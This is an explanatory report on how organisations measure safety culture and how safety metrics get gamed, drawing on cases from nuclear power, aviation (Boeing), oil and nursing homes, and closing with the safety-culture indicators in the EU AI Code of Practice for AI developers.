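If the number of problems didn't change, staff had previously reported at most one in six. The April figure would then be encouraging, but the low reporting in earlier years would be alarming. Alternatively, Boeing may have had more problems, or several people may have reported the same ones. The total number of reports doesn't show which explanation is right.

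An outside check can help show whether a rise in reports comes from more faults or better reporting. Suppose an inspector finds 40 faults at a site, and staff had already reported 10 of them, or 25%. A year later, the number of reports has doubled, and the inspector finds another 40 faults. If staff had already reported 20 of these, they are probably reporting a larger share of faults. If they had reported only 10, the site probably has more faults. With a sample of 40, the true share behind the 25% could be anywhere from 14% to 40%, so a small change would mean little. When NRC inspectors identify a problem, they make a simpler version of this comparison by checking whether the plant had missed chances to find it.

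### Near misses that look like successes

Reporting a near miss helps only if people treat it as a warning. In research published in 2008, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked students and NASA staff to judge the manager of an unmanned spacecraft mission who had skipped safety checks to save time. In one version the mission succeeded, in another a fault appeared but the spacecraft survived by luck, and in a third the same fault destroyed it. The manager made the same decisions in all three, but participants rated him about as highly after the near miss as after the success, and lower after the failure.

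In another experiment, people who knew about earlier near misses chose a riskier option than people who did not. The way someone describes a near miss also matters. In a later study with Matthew Cronin, Dillon and Tinsley found that people took more precautions when a near miss came across as a disaster that almost happened than as an escape. A report on the 8 March kick could accurately have said either that the crew regained control or that they let in almost twice as much fluid as the company's 20-barrel benchmark.

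Peter Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley found a similar pattern outside the laboratory, in a study of US airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines' safety improved after accidents, including other airlines', and after obviously dangerous near misses, but not after near misses with no clear sign of danger. Madsen and Vinit Desai also found that organisations launching rockets into orbit learned more from failures than from successes, and that knowledge gained from failures lasted longer.

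Accidents also bring lawsuits, inspections and new rules, so these studies can't fully separate learning from outside pressure. But they suggest that companies should rank near misses by what could have happened, because ranking them by the damage done may give the most useful warnings the lowest priority.

Repeated near misses can also change what people consider normal. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Hot gas was not supposed to damage the rubber seals in the space shuttle's boosters, but from 1981 engineers sometimes found damage after a flight. They analysed it, concluded that the seals still had a margin of safety, and accepted that amount of damage as normal. On 28 January 1986, after a very cold night, the seals failed on Challenger and seven astronauts died.

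Vaughan found that the people involved had mostly followed NASA's rules, so a compliance audit would have revealed little. They had even questioned their original standard, as in double-loop learning, but each time they loosened it to fit what had already happened. Loosening a standard is sometimes justified, because the original may have been too strict. A useful safeguard is to write down before the next flight how much damage would be a reason to stop, and to require approval from someone outside the project to change that limit.

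Organisations can also count signs that deviations are becoming accepted as normal. The NRC tells inspectors to look for decisions to use faulty parts as they are, looser acceptance criteria, smaller safety margins and repeated repairs of the same equipment. A site could put the number and age of its open exceptions on its scorecard.

### Just culture and its limits

People who make mistakes are often the only ones who know about them, so a just culture has to protect those who make honest errors, but not those who act recklessly. To tell the two apart, James Reason suggested asking whether someone else with similar training could have made the same mistake in the same situation. If so, punishing the person who made it is unlikely to make anyone safer.

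The protection has conditions in practice. When a pilot breaks a rule and reports it to NASA, the FAA can still record a violation, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if:

- she broke the rule by accident
- the event did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
- the FAA has not found her in violation in the past five years
- she reported within ten days of the event or of learning about it.

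Because accidents are excluded, two pilots can make the same slip and only the one lucky enough to avoid an accident is protected. The public might not accept immunity after a fatal crash, but the exclusion may give people less reason to be candid after an accident, when investigators most need their help.

Someone also has to decide what counts as reckless. The technician described earlier signed for four alarm tests he hadn't done because he couldn't reach the alarms. Falsifying a safety record is serious, but his managers may have known that he needed scaffolding and failed to order it. If they alone decide his case, they have a reason to put all the blame on him. An independent panel would be fairer, and it should be able to question the managers too.

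A company's policy can't protect its staff or managers from the courts. The CSB describes companies keeping accident findings confidential on legal grounds because they fear punishment. Some technical findings about Deepwater Horizon came out within a year, but evidence about how the companies had organised the work stayed unpublished for almost three years, until a court released it.

To test whether a just culture policy works, a company can ask an outside panel to decide past disciplinary cases without telling it how much harm resulted or how senior the person was. If managers punished people more harshly than the panel did when the harm was serious or the person was junior, they are punishing bad luck or low status. The company should also ask staff some of the questions that NRC inspectors use: whether reporting a problem is worth their time, whether they hear what happened to their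 reports, and whether a supervisor has to approve a report before it enters the system.

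## How safety scores are gamed and what makes gaming harder

A manager can improve a safety score by making the work safer or by changing what people record, and the second is often quicker. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, recounts the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation, now known as Goodhart's law, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. At about the same time, the psychologist Donald Campbell warned that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more they will corrupt it and distort the activity it should monitor. This distortion matters a great deal for safety. A bad target can produce a false number, and it can also leave an injured worker untreated because proper treatment would put the injury on record.

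### Four ways a measure stops working

*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished in 2018. Only one of them, adversarial Goodhart, requires anyone to cheat.

Regressional Goodhart happens because every score is partly luck, so choosing the top scorer also selects for good luck. In the US nuclear survey, the site averages for training quality had a reliability of about 0.42. A site that scored half a point above average was therefore probably only about 0.2 points better than average. A regulator who knows the reliability can make this correction for every site.

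The correction works less well when some errors are very large. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a measure as the true goal plus an error. If the errors follow a bell curve, a higher score still tends to mean a better result. But if very large errors are common enough compared with real differences, a higher score among the top scores goes with a worse result. A company with no recorded injuries may be very safe, or it may have stopped recording them.

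Extremal Goodhart happens when a relationship that holds in the normal range breaks down outside it. Sites where staff file more near-miss reports may well be more open about danger, but a rule that everyone must file one every day mostly produces reports written to meet the rule. Manheim's later paper, *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), adds that a factor too small to notice at first can come to dominate. For example, more frequent tests of a valve find more faults, until the tests start to wear the valve out.

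Causal Goodhart happens when a measure is correlated with safety but doesn't cause it. At the chemical company Payne and colleagues studied, sites with better housekeeping had fewer small fires the following year. If careful supervisors caused both, paying crews to tidy up before an audit would make the floors cleaner without reducing fires.

In adversarial Goodhart, people manipulate the measure on purpose, for example by recording a broken bone as a first aid case. Collecting more data reduces the role of luck, but it doesn't help if a manager falsifies all of it.

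### Why rewarding one task can harm another

Strong incentives can do damage even if everyone reports honestly. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model a worker who divides his effort between several tasks, some of which his employer can't measure. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a rate for each measured result:

pay = fixed wage + rate × measured result

Suppose a technician at the petrol site divides his week between testing alarms, which his manager can count, and looking for faults that no procedure mentions, which she can't. An hour of either is equally tiring. If she pays him a bonus for each test, he can earn more without working harder by moving hours from looking to testing, so he stops looking. He has a reason to do both only if they pay the same, and since she can't pay for looking, she must pay nothing extra for testing. A fixed wage can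 therefore be best even when one task is easy to measure and the worker would respond strongly to a bonus.

This assumes the technician does a reasonable week's work without a bonus and doesn't care whether the site burns down. Real technicians do care, so few would drop the unrewarded task completely. The model is still a good guide to the direction of the effect, and it fits companies such as Transocean, whose bonuses rewarded low injury figures but not keeping wells under control.

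Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest putting the tasks that are easy to measure in one job and the rest in another. One technician could then earn a bonus for tests while a colleague on a fixed wage looks for unexpected faults. A small site may not have enough staff for this. The bonus would also give the first technician a reason to sign for tests he hadn't done. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who gave her students the answers to a state test to improve her performance rating.

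### How people game safety scores

Most gaming of safety scores takes one of six forms. Each tends to leave signs that someone can look for:

| Method | Example | Sign in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Not reporting | A worker bandages his own cut so that his crew keeps its bonus | Minor injuries fall, but serious ones, which are harder to hide, do not |
| Reclassifying | A manager records a broken bone as first aid | First aid cases rise as recordable injuries fall, and clinic records disagree |
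| Coaching | A supervisor tells staff which survey answers head office wants | A team's answers are nearly identical, and people tell outside interviewers something else |
| Closing on paper | Someone marks a repair as done after only ordering the part | Closures bunch just before the deadline, and the same fault returns |
| Choosing easy indicators | A site reports attendance at training instead of failed alarms | Results stay near 100% and never trigger any action |
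| Moving the threshold | Managers raise the limit for overdue repairs from 5 to 15 | The score improves on the day the rule changes, but not under the old rule |

These signs justify a check but don't prove gaming. Closures also bunch at the end of a planned shutdown, because people finish the work then. A new threshold may be fairer than the old one, so the company should report results under both for a year and explain the change. AI developers that revise their published safety commitments should do the same.

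### How much goes unreported

Kyung, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors*, reviewed 20 US studies of whether workers reported injuries and illnesses to their employer or claimed workers' compensation, the insurance that covers treatment and lost wages. The share who did not report ranged from 20% to 91%, partly because the studies measured different things. The lowest figure is the share of injured carpenter apprentices who had never reported an injury to their employer, and the highest is the share of nursing home workers with recent back pain who hadn't claimed for it. Reporting also varied with severity. In a study of Michigan workers with strain injuries, 74% had not filed a claim, compared with 25% of those who had missed more than a week of work.

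Matching two sets of records avoids relying on people's memories. In 2008 Boden and Ozonoff compared compensation claims in six states with a government survey based on companies' own injury logs. Of the injuries that appeared in either source, the survey included 51% to 76%, depending on the state, and the claims included 65% to 93%. *Construction Workers' Reasons for Not Reporting Work-Related Injuries* (Moore, 2013) describes a comparison covering 433 construction companies at Denver's airport, where compensation claims gave an injury rate twice the published one. Some of these gaps arise because the two systems count slightly different things.

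Much of the rest is probably due to neglect or confusion. *Evaluation of the characteristics of workers injured on the job requiring hospitalization* cites research in Washington State which found that 90% of employers had failed to record injuries correctly for the government survey, and it is unlikely that all of them were cheating.

Workers seem to leave more injuries unreported where the safety climate is worse. *Why Workers Hesitate to Report Their Work-Related Musculoskeletal Symptoms* cites a study in which 81% of eligible injuries went unreported in organisations with a poor safety climate, compared with 47% in those with a good one. If two such organisations had the same number of injuries, the one with the poor climate would look nearly three times as safe, judged by reported injuries.

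US nursing homes must report residents' serious falls, and the government publishes each home's rate to help families choose a home. In the largest recent comparison, the health department's inspector general checked these reports against hospital bills (HHS OIG, *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury*, 2025). In one year, the homes left out 18,369 of 42,236 falls that had put a resident in hospital. Homes with the lowest published fall rates left out almost two thirds of their falls, while those with the highest rates left out about one third.

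The investigators did not establish why. A home that leaves out more falls will have a lower rate whether its staff are dishonest or just careless, so this pattern isn't proof of gaming, and another result points away from it. Homes left out 54% of short-stay residents' falls but only 27% of long-stay residents' falls, even though the long-stay fall rate counts towards a home's star rating. A home that was mainly trying to improve its stars would leave out a larger share of the long-stay falls. For a family choosing a home, the reason makes little difference, because a low published rate may mean only that the home keeps poor records.

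### Do safety bonuses make people hide injuries?

Many companies give workers cash, prizes or meals for safety. Rate-based schemes reward low numbers of reported injuries, while behaviour-based schemes reward actions such as pointing out a hazard. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) estimated that in 2010 about 22% of US manufacturers had a rate-based scheme and 14% had a behaviour-based one. Pressure from customers may encourage rate-based schemes. Among manufacturers that did contract work, 38% of those whose customers had asked for their injury rates had a rate-based scheme, compared with 13% of those whose customers had not.

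There is little direct evidence that incentive schemes suppress injury reporting. GAO found six studies of these schemes published between 2001 and 2011. Only two tested the effect on reporting, and neither found an effect. However, one of the two relied on nurses' impressions of how often people at their workplace reported injuries. Researchers also rarely have access to workers' medical records, so they usually can't detect injuries that workers hide from their employers.

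GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2009) surveyed a random sample of health practitioners who treat workers. More than a third said that company officials or workers had asked them for treatment that was inadequate but would keep an injury off the record. One described a manager who took an injured worker from one provider to another until someone certified that he needed only first aid. About 53% had felt pressure from company officials to play down injuries, and 47% from workers. Of those who had felt pressure from workers, 61% knew of incentive schemes at the sites they served, compared with 41% of those who had not. This is only a correlation, but we would expect it if the schemes give workers a reason to hide injuries.

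Punishing workers for injuries may discourage reporting more than rewarding them for having none. Lipscomb, Nolan and colleagues (2013), in *Safety, Incentives, and the Reporting of Work-Related Injuries Among Union Carpenters*, surveyed 1,020 apprentices anonymously in their classrooms. Of the 70 respondents whose sites disciplined or threatened injured workers, 24% said that people there reported injuries always or most of the time, compared with 48% of those on other sites. But on sites that rewarded individuals for having no injuries, reporting was about 23% more common. The rewards probably didn't make people more honest, since these sites were also more likely to coach workers on safety and may have been better organised.

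### A nuclear contractor's false injury rates

Walter Cardin was a safety manager for the Shaw Group, a contractor that did maintenance and construction at three Tennessee Valley Authority nuclear sites. The authority paid the company bonuses that depended partly on its injury figures. According to *Former Shaw Group Safety Manager At TVA Nuclear Sites Sentenced* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2013), Cardin gave false information about injuries between 2004 and 2006, and the company collected more than $2.5 million in bonuses based on it.

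Prosecutors presented evidence of over 80 injuries that Cardin had not recorded properly, including broken bones and torn ligaments. When an injury put a bonus at risk, he classified it as not recordable, not work-related or not serious enough to cause lost working time, according to ISHN's *Contractor falsified safety health records in order to collect bonuses*. Some workers testified that they had received proper treatment late or not at all. At his trial, Cardin denied knowing that the bonuses depended on his classifications, but investigators had found emails and other papers in his desk that discussed the link. The judge sentenced him to 78 months in prison, and the company repaid about $6.2 million, according to World Nuclear News' *Jail sentence for falsification*.

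The false figures concerned personal safety, not the reactors. But the prosecutors also said that workers at the sites had become more reluctant to report injuries, and people who have learned not to report injuries may not report faulty equipment either. Investigators needed six years and more than 500,000 documents to establish what had happened, so few companies could expect a routine audit to uncover such a fraud.

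### A falling count that hides a rise

An invented example shows how easily under-reporting can turn a deterioration into an apparent success:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True incidents | 100 | 110 |
| Share that staff report | 60% | 40% |
| Recorded incidents | 60 | 44 |

Suppose a site has 100 incidents in one year and records 60 of them. The next year it has 110 incidents but records only 40% of them, or 44. The site has become 10% more dangerous, but its recorded count has fallen by 27%. If its managers had a bonus for cutting recorded incidents by a quarter, they would get it. At the 40% reporting rate, true incidents could have risen to 150 before the recorded count was as high as in the first year.

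Managers can detect this if someone else also keeps records. Suppose a local clinic treats people after 50 of the incidents each year. In the first year 30 of those 50 are also in the company's log, and in the second year only 20 are. If the incidents that reach the clinic are no more likely than others to be in the log, then:

true incidents ≈ incidents in log × incidents at clinic / incidents in both

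The formula gives an estimated 60 × 50 / 30 = 100 incidents for the first year and 44 × 50 / 20 = 110 for the second. The margins of error are about ±15 and ±26, so the managers still can't tell whether incidents rose or fell. But they can see that reporting got worse, so the drop from 60 to 44 doesn't justify praise or a bonus. Serious injuries are more likely to appear in both sets of records, so the formula will usually underestimate the total.

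### Making gaming harder

The simplest defence is to keep data that people need for learning out of pay decisions. NASA's confidential reports from pilots work this way. Companies can also ensure that whoever classifies injuries or tests alarms earns the same whatever the result. By contrast, Cardin's classifications helped decide whether his employer got its bonus. Separation is hardest for senior managers, because their boards will judge them by the same figures even if no formula links the figures to their pay.

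Paired measures make cheating harder because improving one number dishonestly tends to worsen the other. A site can report how quickly it closes repairs alongside the share that still work six months later, or recorded injuries alongside clinic visits. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* recommends using several metrics and adding qualitative accounts. A manager can still falsify both measures, so at least one should come from someone outside the manager's control.

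The nursing home investigation used an independent source, hospital bills, which record treatment for a fall whether or not the home reports it. The agency that publishes the rates has agreed to improve its data and is working on a new measure that adds hospital records, but the inspector general still lists both of the investigation's recommendations as open and unimplemented. A petrol company could similarly check repairs marked as done against purchases of spare parts. These checks work only for events that leave a trace elsewhere, so they can't reveal an unreported near miss that only one person saw.

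Unannounced checks can cover some of the rest. If staff closed 10% of repairs only on paper, an inspector who visited 22 repairs at random would have a 90% chance of finding at least one. But the checks have to be frequent enough to worry people. GAO found in 2009 that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, audited the injury records of about 250 of 130,000 high-hazard worksites a year. At that rate, a site could expect an audit once every 520 years. Even if every audit caught every false record, only a penalty of more than $5 million would have deterred a manager who gained $10,000 from a false record. The audits also came about two years late and did not always include interviews with workers, the people most likely to know about a missing injury.

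Rotating the indicators stops people from preparing only for the ones they know about. An assessor could closely examine three of a site's nine critical controls, chosen at random, each quarter, which would give staff a reason to maintain all nine. But changing every indicator would destroy the trends that managers need, so it is better to keep a few measures fixed and rotate the detailed checks.

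Companies can also reward people for finding problems. OSHA prefers incentives for identifying hazards or helping to investigate near misses, and its guidance suggests modest rewards, such as T-shirts for safety committee members, according to Insurance Journal's *Do Safety Incentives Discourage Reporting of Job Injuries?* (2012). One study that GAO reviewed found fewer injuries with schemes that reward particular behaviours and no effect from schemes that reward low injury rates. But people can game rewards for finding problems too, by reporting trivial hazards or the same one repeatedly. Someone outside the team should decide which reports deserve a reward, based on the harm that could have resulted.

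### The case for attaching consequences

Critics of these defences can reply that managers ignore measures that have no consequences. Texas City offers some support for this, as staff there completed fewer process safety actions on time after BP dropped that measure from the bonus. In GAO's 2009 survey, 72% of health practitioners said that incentive schemes motivate people to work safely, but more than three quarters also believed that the schemes sometimes lead workers to avoid reporting injuries. One of the carpenters wrote that prizes were the only thing he had seen work, while another described crews hiding injuries to earn a bonus at 100 days.

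Three of the six studies that GAO reviewed found that injury rates fell under some kind of incentive scheme. But rates would also fall if workers stopped reporting injuries, so studies of injury rates can't show whether the schemes make work safer. A better test would measure something workers can't easily hide, such as hospital admissions or alarm failures found by outsiders, and compare sites that pay a bonus with sites that don't.

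The critics are right that a bad result must have consequences, but these don't have to include a loss of pay. A failed alarm test can stop deliveries to the tank and bring in a repair crew without penalising the technician who found the fault. Managers still have a reason to hide failures, because stopping deliveries loses money, so someone independent has to repeat some of the tests. If a company does want to tie pay to safety, the condition of critical controls is a better basis than the number of injuries, provided outsiders verify it. The harshest penalties should be for falsifying records, and they should apply to managers who made honest work impossible as well as to the people who signed them.

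## Bringing in outside assessors

An outside assessor's simplest job is to check whether a company's figures are true. A good assessor also looks for problems the figures leave out because nobody thought to measure them or because staff won't admit them to their managers. For example, at a petrol site with few written reports of faulty alarms, she may learn that technicians mention faults to their supervisor in passing, and that he deals with some and forgets the others. Managers at that site could have a scorecard with correct figures and still not know how many alarms were faulty.

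Outsiders who have worked elsewhere notice habits that staff take for granted. But they stay only a few weeks, depend on the company for documents and access, and tend to see people on their best behaviour, so they need to use several methods.

### How an assessment works

The NRC's April 2025 guidance describes how its own staff assess safety culture at a nuclear plant. They start with documents, including budgets, staffing studies, bonus rules and the minutes of senior managers' meetings, and look for evidence that safety came first when it conflicted with cost.

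Then assessors talk to people at every level, alone or in groups. The NRC picks the members of each group at random, so the plant can't choose its most contented staff. Assessors also watch people at work and count what they do. For instance, they may compare how often managers mention deadlines in meetings with how often they mention nuclear safety.

At least two assessors must independently examine each trait of safety culture, using at least two methods. They disregard low morale unless it contributes significantly to a weak safety culture, because an organisation with unhappy staff isn't necessarily unsafe.

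A survey can reach people whom the assessors don't have time to interview. When a plant hires outsiders to run one, the NRC's *Supplemental Inspection Response to Action Matrix Column 4 (Multiple/Repetitive Degraded Cornerstone) Inputs* (2022) sets an expected response rate of 60% to 70% for surveys done by post or online, and a goal of 80% of the site for surveys handed out in person to everyone. NRC staff also check whether the survey missed a particular group, such as the night shift.

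Assessors can learn a lot by asking managers and staff the same question. Suppose an assessor asks 20 managers and 40 technicians at a petrol company whether a delivery would stop if the tank's alarm failed. Eighteen managers (90%) and 18 technicians (45%) say yes. The gap is 45 percentage points, with a margin of error of about ±20, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The assessor can check the records of the last ten alarm failures to find out who is right, which the gap alone doesn't show. If deliveries stopped after only four of those failures, the managers are sincere but wrong, and a survey of managers alone would have supported their false belief.

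### Confidential review by the industry

The US nuclear industry set up INPO, its own safety organisation, in 1979 after the Three Mile Island accident. INPO teams visit each plant about every two years, according to the part INPO wrote of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*. The larger reviews have typically used 18 to 25 specialists, who watch crews handle simulated emergencies and examine areas such as maintenance, training and safety culture. Between these reviews, a smaller team visits with a core of four people, and more if the plant is doing badly. INPO borrows many of its reviewers from other plants, and expected about 650 for short assignments in 2025.

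The visiting team rates the plant from 1 to 5 and presents its results to the company's chief executive in person. It often adds impressions it can't yet support with data. An experienced operator's hunch that a crew has become complacent wouldn't appear on a scorecard, but a chief executive may want to hear it before something goes wrong.

The public never sees the ratings, but INPO gives its reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the operators' collective insurer, and the results affect what each operator pays for insurance. If a company won't fix a serious problem, INPO can go to its chief executive, then to its board, and finally suspend its membership.

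However, the companies that INPO rates also govern it. Its board consists of its own chief executive and those of member companies, whose dues provide most of its roughly $110 million budget. The NRC is only a partial check, because its staff can observe INPO's plant evaluations only if the operator agrees. GAO found in 1991 that the NRC did not routinely use INPO's reports. INPO does make sure that the NRC hears about any breach of federal rules it finds.

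The insurance link also discourages candour. INPO keeps its reports confidential so that staff will speak frankly, but a plant that pays more for insurance after a bad rating has a reason to coach its staff before the visit.

INPO reports that far fewer plants now get low ratings. This doesn't show that its reviews work, because all US nuclear operators are members, so there are no unreviewed plants for comparison.

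The reviews may soon matter more because the NRC is cutting back its own inspections. The commissioners have told staff to assess the effects by December 2028 and then review whether the NRC's agreement with INPO needs updating. If private reviews replace public inspections, the public will know less about the plants.

### Assessments by invitation and by order

The IAEA assesses safety culture at nuclear organisations that ask for it. Its *ISCA review mission* describes a visit of two to three weeks by at least two experts. The experts use interviews, focus groups, questionnaires, documents and observation to describe the culture, and compare it with the agency's standards. They return 18 to 24 months later to see whether the organisation has followed their advice.

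The agency also offers broader reviews of how a plant operates. Countries have requested these more often since the 2011 Fukushima accident, according to the IAEA (2021). But the organisations that most need a review may be the least willing to invite one.

A regulator can avoid this problem by ordering an assessment. When a US nuclear plant falls to column 4 of the NRC's oversight system, the NRC expects it to hire outsiders to assess its safety culture. The team can't include anyone from the company, and its members need experience with such assessments, preferably at nuclear sites. The assessment has to cover contractors and corporate executives as well as plant staff.

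The NRC then decides how much of the work to repeat. If the assessment was sound, NRC staff concentrate on how the company is responding to it. If it left out a department, they interview people there. If it was poor, they may do a full assessment of their own. The hired assessors therefore have a reason to be thorough even though the company chose them. The NRC also examines whether its own oversight detected the plant's decline in time, but it doesn't publish its conclusion.

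This system's main weakness is that the order comes late. No US reactor was in column 4 in 2025, so the requirement applied to none. An NRC review team once recommended letting the agency evaluate safety culture at column 2 plants when warranted.

### The review of Boeing

Two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In 2020 Congress ordered an outside review of the company's safety management. One concern was that the US aviation regulator, the FAA, relies on over 1,000 Boeing employees to approve designs and inspect aircraft on its behalf. These employees must be able to refuse an approval that Boeing wants.

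A panel of 24 experts began work in March 2023 and published its findings on 26 February 2024 in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*. The members came from NASA, the FAA, airlines, unions, other aerospace companies and universities, and one was a lawyer. They worked in three teams:

- **Documents:** Boeing supplied more than 4,000 pages, including over 100 policies and procedures.
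- **Surveys:** the team analysed seven surveys that Boeing and two of its unions had already run.
- **Interviews:** the panel held more than 250, each lasting at least an hour, with people ranging from assembly workers to a member of Boeing's board. It also interviewed FAA staff.

The panel made 27 findings and 53 recommendations. Boeing's documented safety management system matched the frameworks of the FAA and ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, and the FAA had accepted it in 2020. Boeing had also adopted James Reason's five components of safety culture. But many employees didn't know what the system was for or what part they played in it, and the panel saw a "disconnect" between senior managers and everyone else. The documents also kept changing, and one new version of the main manual described its changes only as "Major Rewrite".

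Few people at any level of Boeing knew much about its safety metrics. The company had a dashboard of them, but many employees and some managers were unaware of it or couldn't tell the measures apart. Boeing measured how many people had completed safety training, but not what they had learned. When the panel asked for figures on whether Boeing's efforts to support the employees who act for the FAA had worked, the company provided none.

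Boeing had moved those employees into a separate organisation, which the panel thought had reduced interference. But they could still face retaliation, particularly over their pay and their ranking for furloughs (temporary layoffs). Elsewhere in the company, a manager could end up investigating a safety report about his own department.

Most employees preferred telling their manager about a problem to using Boeing's "Speak Up" system, partly because they doubted that the system was anonymous. Managers did not always enter these reports into the safety system, so the sharp rise in Speak Up reports described earlier is weak evidence of how many concerns staff raised.

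The panel's evidence has some weaknesses. The panel wrote that "many" employees or "a majority" lacked some piece of knowledge, but gave no percentages, so nobody can use its report to measure whether the gap between managers and staff has narrowed. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. The panel also expected Boeing to prove its commitment to safety, so some findings mean only that the company hadn't done so. Still, the documents, surveys and interviews mostly supported the main conclusions, which makes them fairly convincing.

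The 737 Max blowout of January 2024 happened ten months into the review. The experts did not investigate it, but they wrote that such problems had increased their concerns. Their report came out after the blowout, so it can't count as a prediction.

### What Boeing and the FAA did next

The panel gave Boeing six months to produce an action plan. Boeing replied that it had taken important steps but had more work to do, according to Flying's *FAA Critical of Boeing Safety Culture*. After the blowout, the FAA limited production of the 737 Max to 38 aircraft a month.

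In May 2024 Boeing gave the FAA an improvement plan with six production measures for the regulator to monitor:

- the share of employees who are proficient at their jobs
- hours spent correcting defects in parts from suppliers and Boeing's own parts factories
- shortages of parts
- hours of rework in final assembly
- jobs still unfinished when an aircraft leaves the factory
- defects found in finished aircraft before delivery.

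The FAA raised the limit on Boeing's 737 MAX production to 42 a month in October 2025 and, after further inspections, supported an increase to 47 in May 2026, according to AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing’s Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says*. Head Topics' *Boeing Targets 47 Monthly 737s by Early 2027* reports that Boeing was still building about 42 a month in late 2026 and expected to reach 47 by early 2027.

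Boeing now has standard criteria for deciding when an aircraft can move to the next stage of the production line, and says they have helped halve the number of jobs that workers finish out of sequence. That number is useful to track because out-of-sequence work contributed to the 2024 blowout, but the figure comes from Boeing itself.

None of the six measures would show whether staff still fear retaliation. This is more pressing now because Boeing plans to cut 5% of its 50,000 commercial aircraft jobs, and people may be less willing to raise concerns while their managers decide whom to keep. To find out, someone independent would have to interview a random sample of staff, publish the percentages and repeat the interviews later.

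### Confidentiality and independence

The Boeing panel signed non-disclosure agreements, a compromise between INPO's secrecy and full publication. Its members could read confidential documents but could not quote them or use assistants to search them. Readers therefore have to trust the panel's account of those documents, but they can ask Boeing what it has done about each of the 53 recommendations. Nobody outside the industry can do that after an INPO review. Other industries can also learn from a published report. Najmedin Meshkati, a panel member, told The Air Current that the panel's findings apply to healthcare, oil and gas, and nuclear power.

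Companies that invite outside reviewers, including AI developers, could keep interview notes and technical secrets confidential but publish the scope, methods, main findings and their own response. Publishing the scope is especially important because a company can get a favourable report by keeping assessors away from its worst department.

Independence can conflict with expertise, because the people who know an industry best usually work in it. The Boeing panel included the manager of the FAA office that oversees Boeing, the president of the union that represents Boeing's machinists, and employees of airlines and engine makers that do business with the company. Only two seats were reserved for independent experts. These ties could have softened the report, but the members' interests differed, which made it harder for any one group to control the result. The panel did criticise the FAA, whose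 managers had sometimes made agreements with Boeing that overruled the agency's own specialists without consulting them.

A team with no links to the industry might not know which questions to ask. A mixed team is probably best, as long as members disclose their interests and the company can't edit the report.

### Whether assessors agree with each other

The NRC calls an insight reliable if several assessors reach it independently, but gives no figure for how often they do. INPO also gives no figure for how often its teams agree on ratings, so it is unclear whether a plant that one team rated 2 would have received a 3 from another.

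The percentage of agreement alone would be misleading. If two assessors each judge 90% of items healthy, they will agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two assessors agree on 90% of the items and would be expected to agree on 82% by chance, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. Their agreement is therefore less than half of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

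A company could measure this by having two teams assess the same site and record their ratings before discussing them. At least one team should interview staff before reading about the site's accidents or its regulator's verdict. Otherwise, both teams may agree that the culture is poor only because they expected it to be.

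## What is measured at AI developers today and what carries over

Outsiders know much less about how AI developers manage danger than about how nuclear plants do. No regulator publishes quarterly results for each developer, as the NRC does for reactors. The public has to rely on a few new reporting rules, ratings by advocacy groups, and what the companies choose to disclose. A series of incidents in 2026 provides more useful evidence because it shows what OpenAI did when its controls failed.

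### What the rules ask for

The European Union comes closest to asking AI developers to measure their safety culture. Its AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, meaning risks of very large-scale harm. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out one way to meet those duties. Signing it is voluntary, since companies may show compliance in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying rules since August 2026.

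Companies that sign commit to promoting "a healthy risk culture", and the Code gives seven examples of indicators. The right-hand column below is not in the Code. It suggests evidence that an assessor could ask for:

| Example indicator in the Code | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the company's safety framework to staff | Share of staff who can say what would stop a release |
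| Staff can challenge decisions about risk | Recent decisions that changed after a challenge |
| Incentives and independence discourage excessive risk-taking | Bonus rules, and who decides the risk assessors' pay |
| Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know how to, and understand the framework | Response rate, and results for each department |
| Staff use internal reporting channels, and the company acts on reports | Share of reports that led to a change someone checked |
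| The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year | Date of the last notice |
| The company does not retaliate against people who inform the authorities | Outside review of their later pay, ratings and dismissals |

The annual notice is the easiest of these to verify and probably the least informative. The survey is more promising, but the Code sets no minimum response rate or score and doesn't require companies to publish the results. A company could survey its staff by e-mail, hear from 15% of them, and report that staff feel comfortable. The indicator on reporting channels is ambiguous in the same way as Boeing's "Speak Up" figures, because more reports can mean either that staff are more candid or that there are more problems.

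The Code has firmer rules about who does what. At larger companies, the executive who monitors systemic risk must not also run research or product development. Management must also oversee whether the people responsible for risk have enough staff, money and computing power. An assessor can check both requirements using an organisation chart and a budget.

Signatories must also report serious incidents. The deadline for a first report is two days if a model contributes to serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property or the environment. A final report is due within 60 days of resolving the incident and must include a root cause analysis and any relevant patterns, such as data on near misses.

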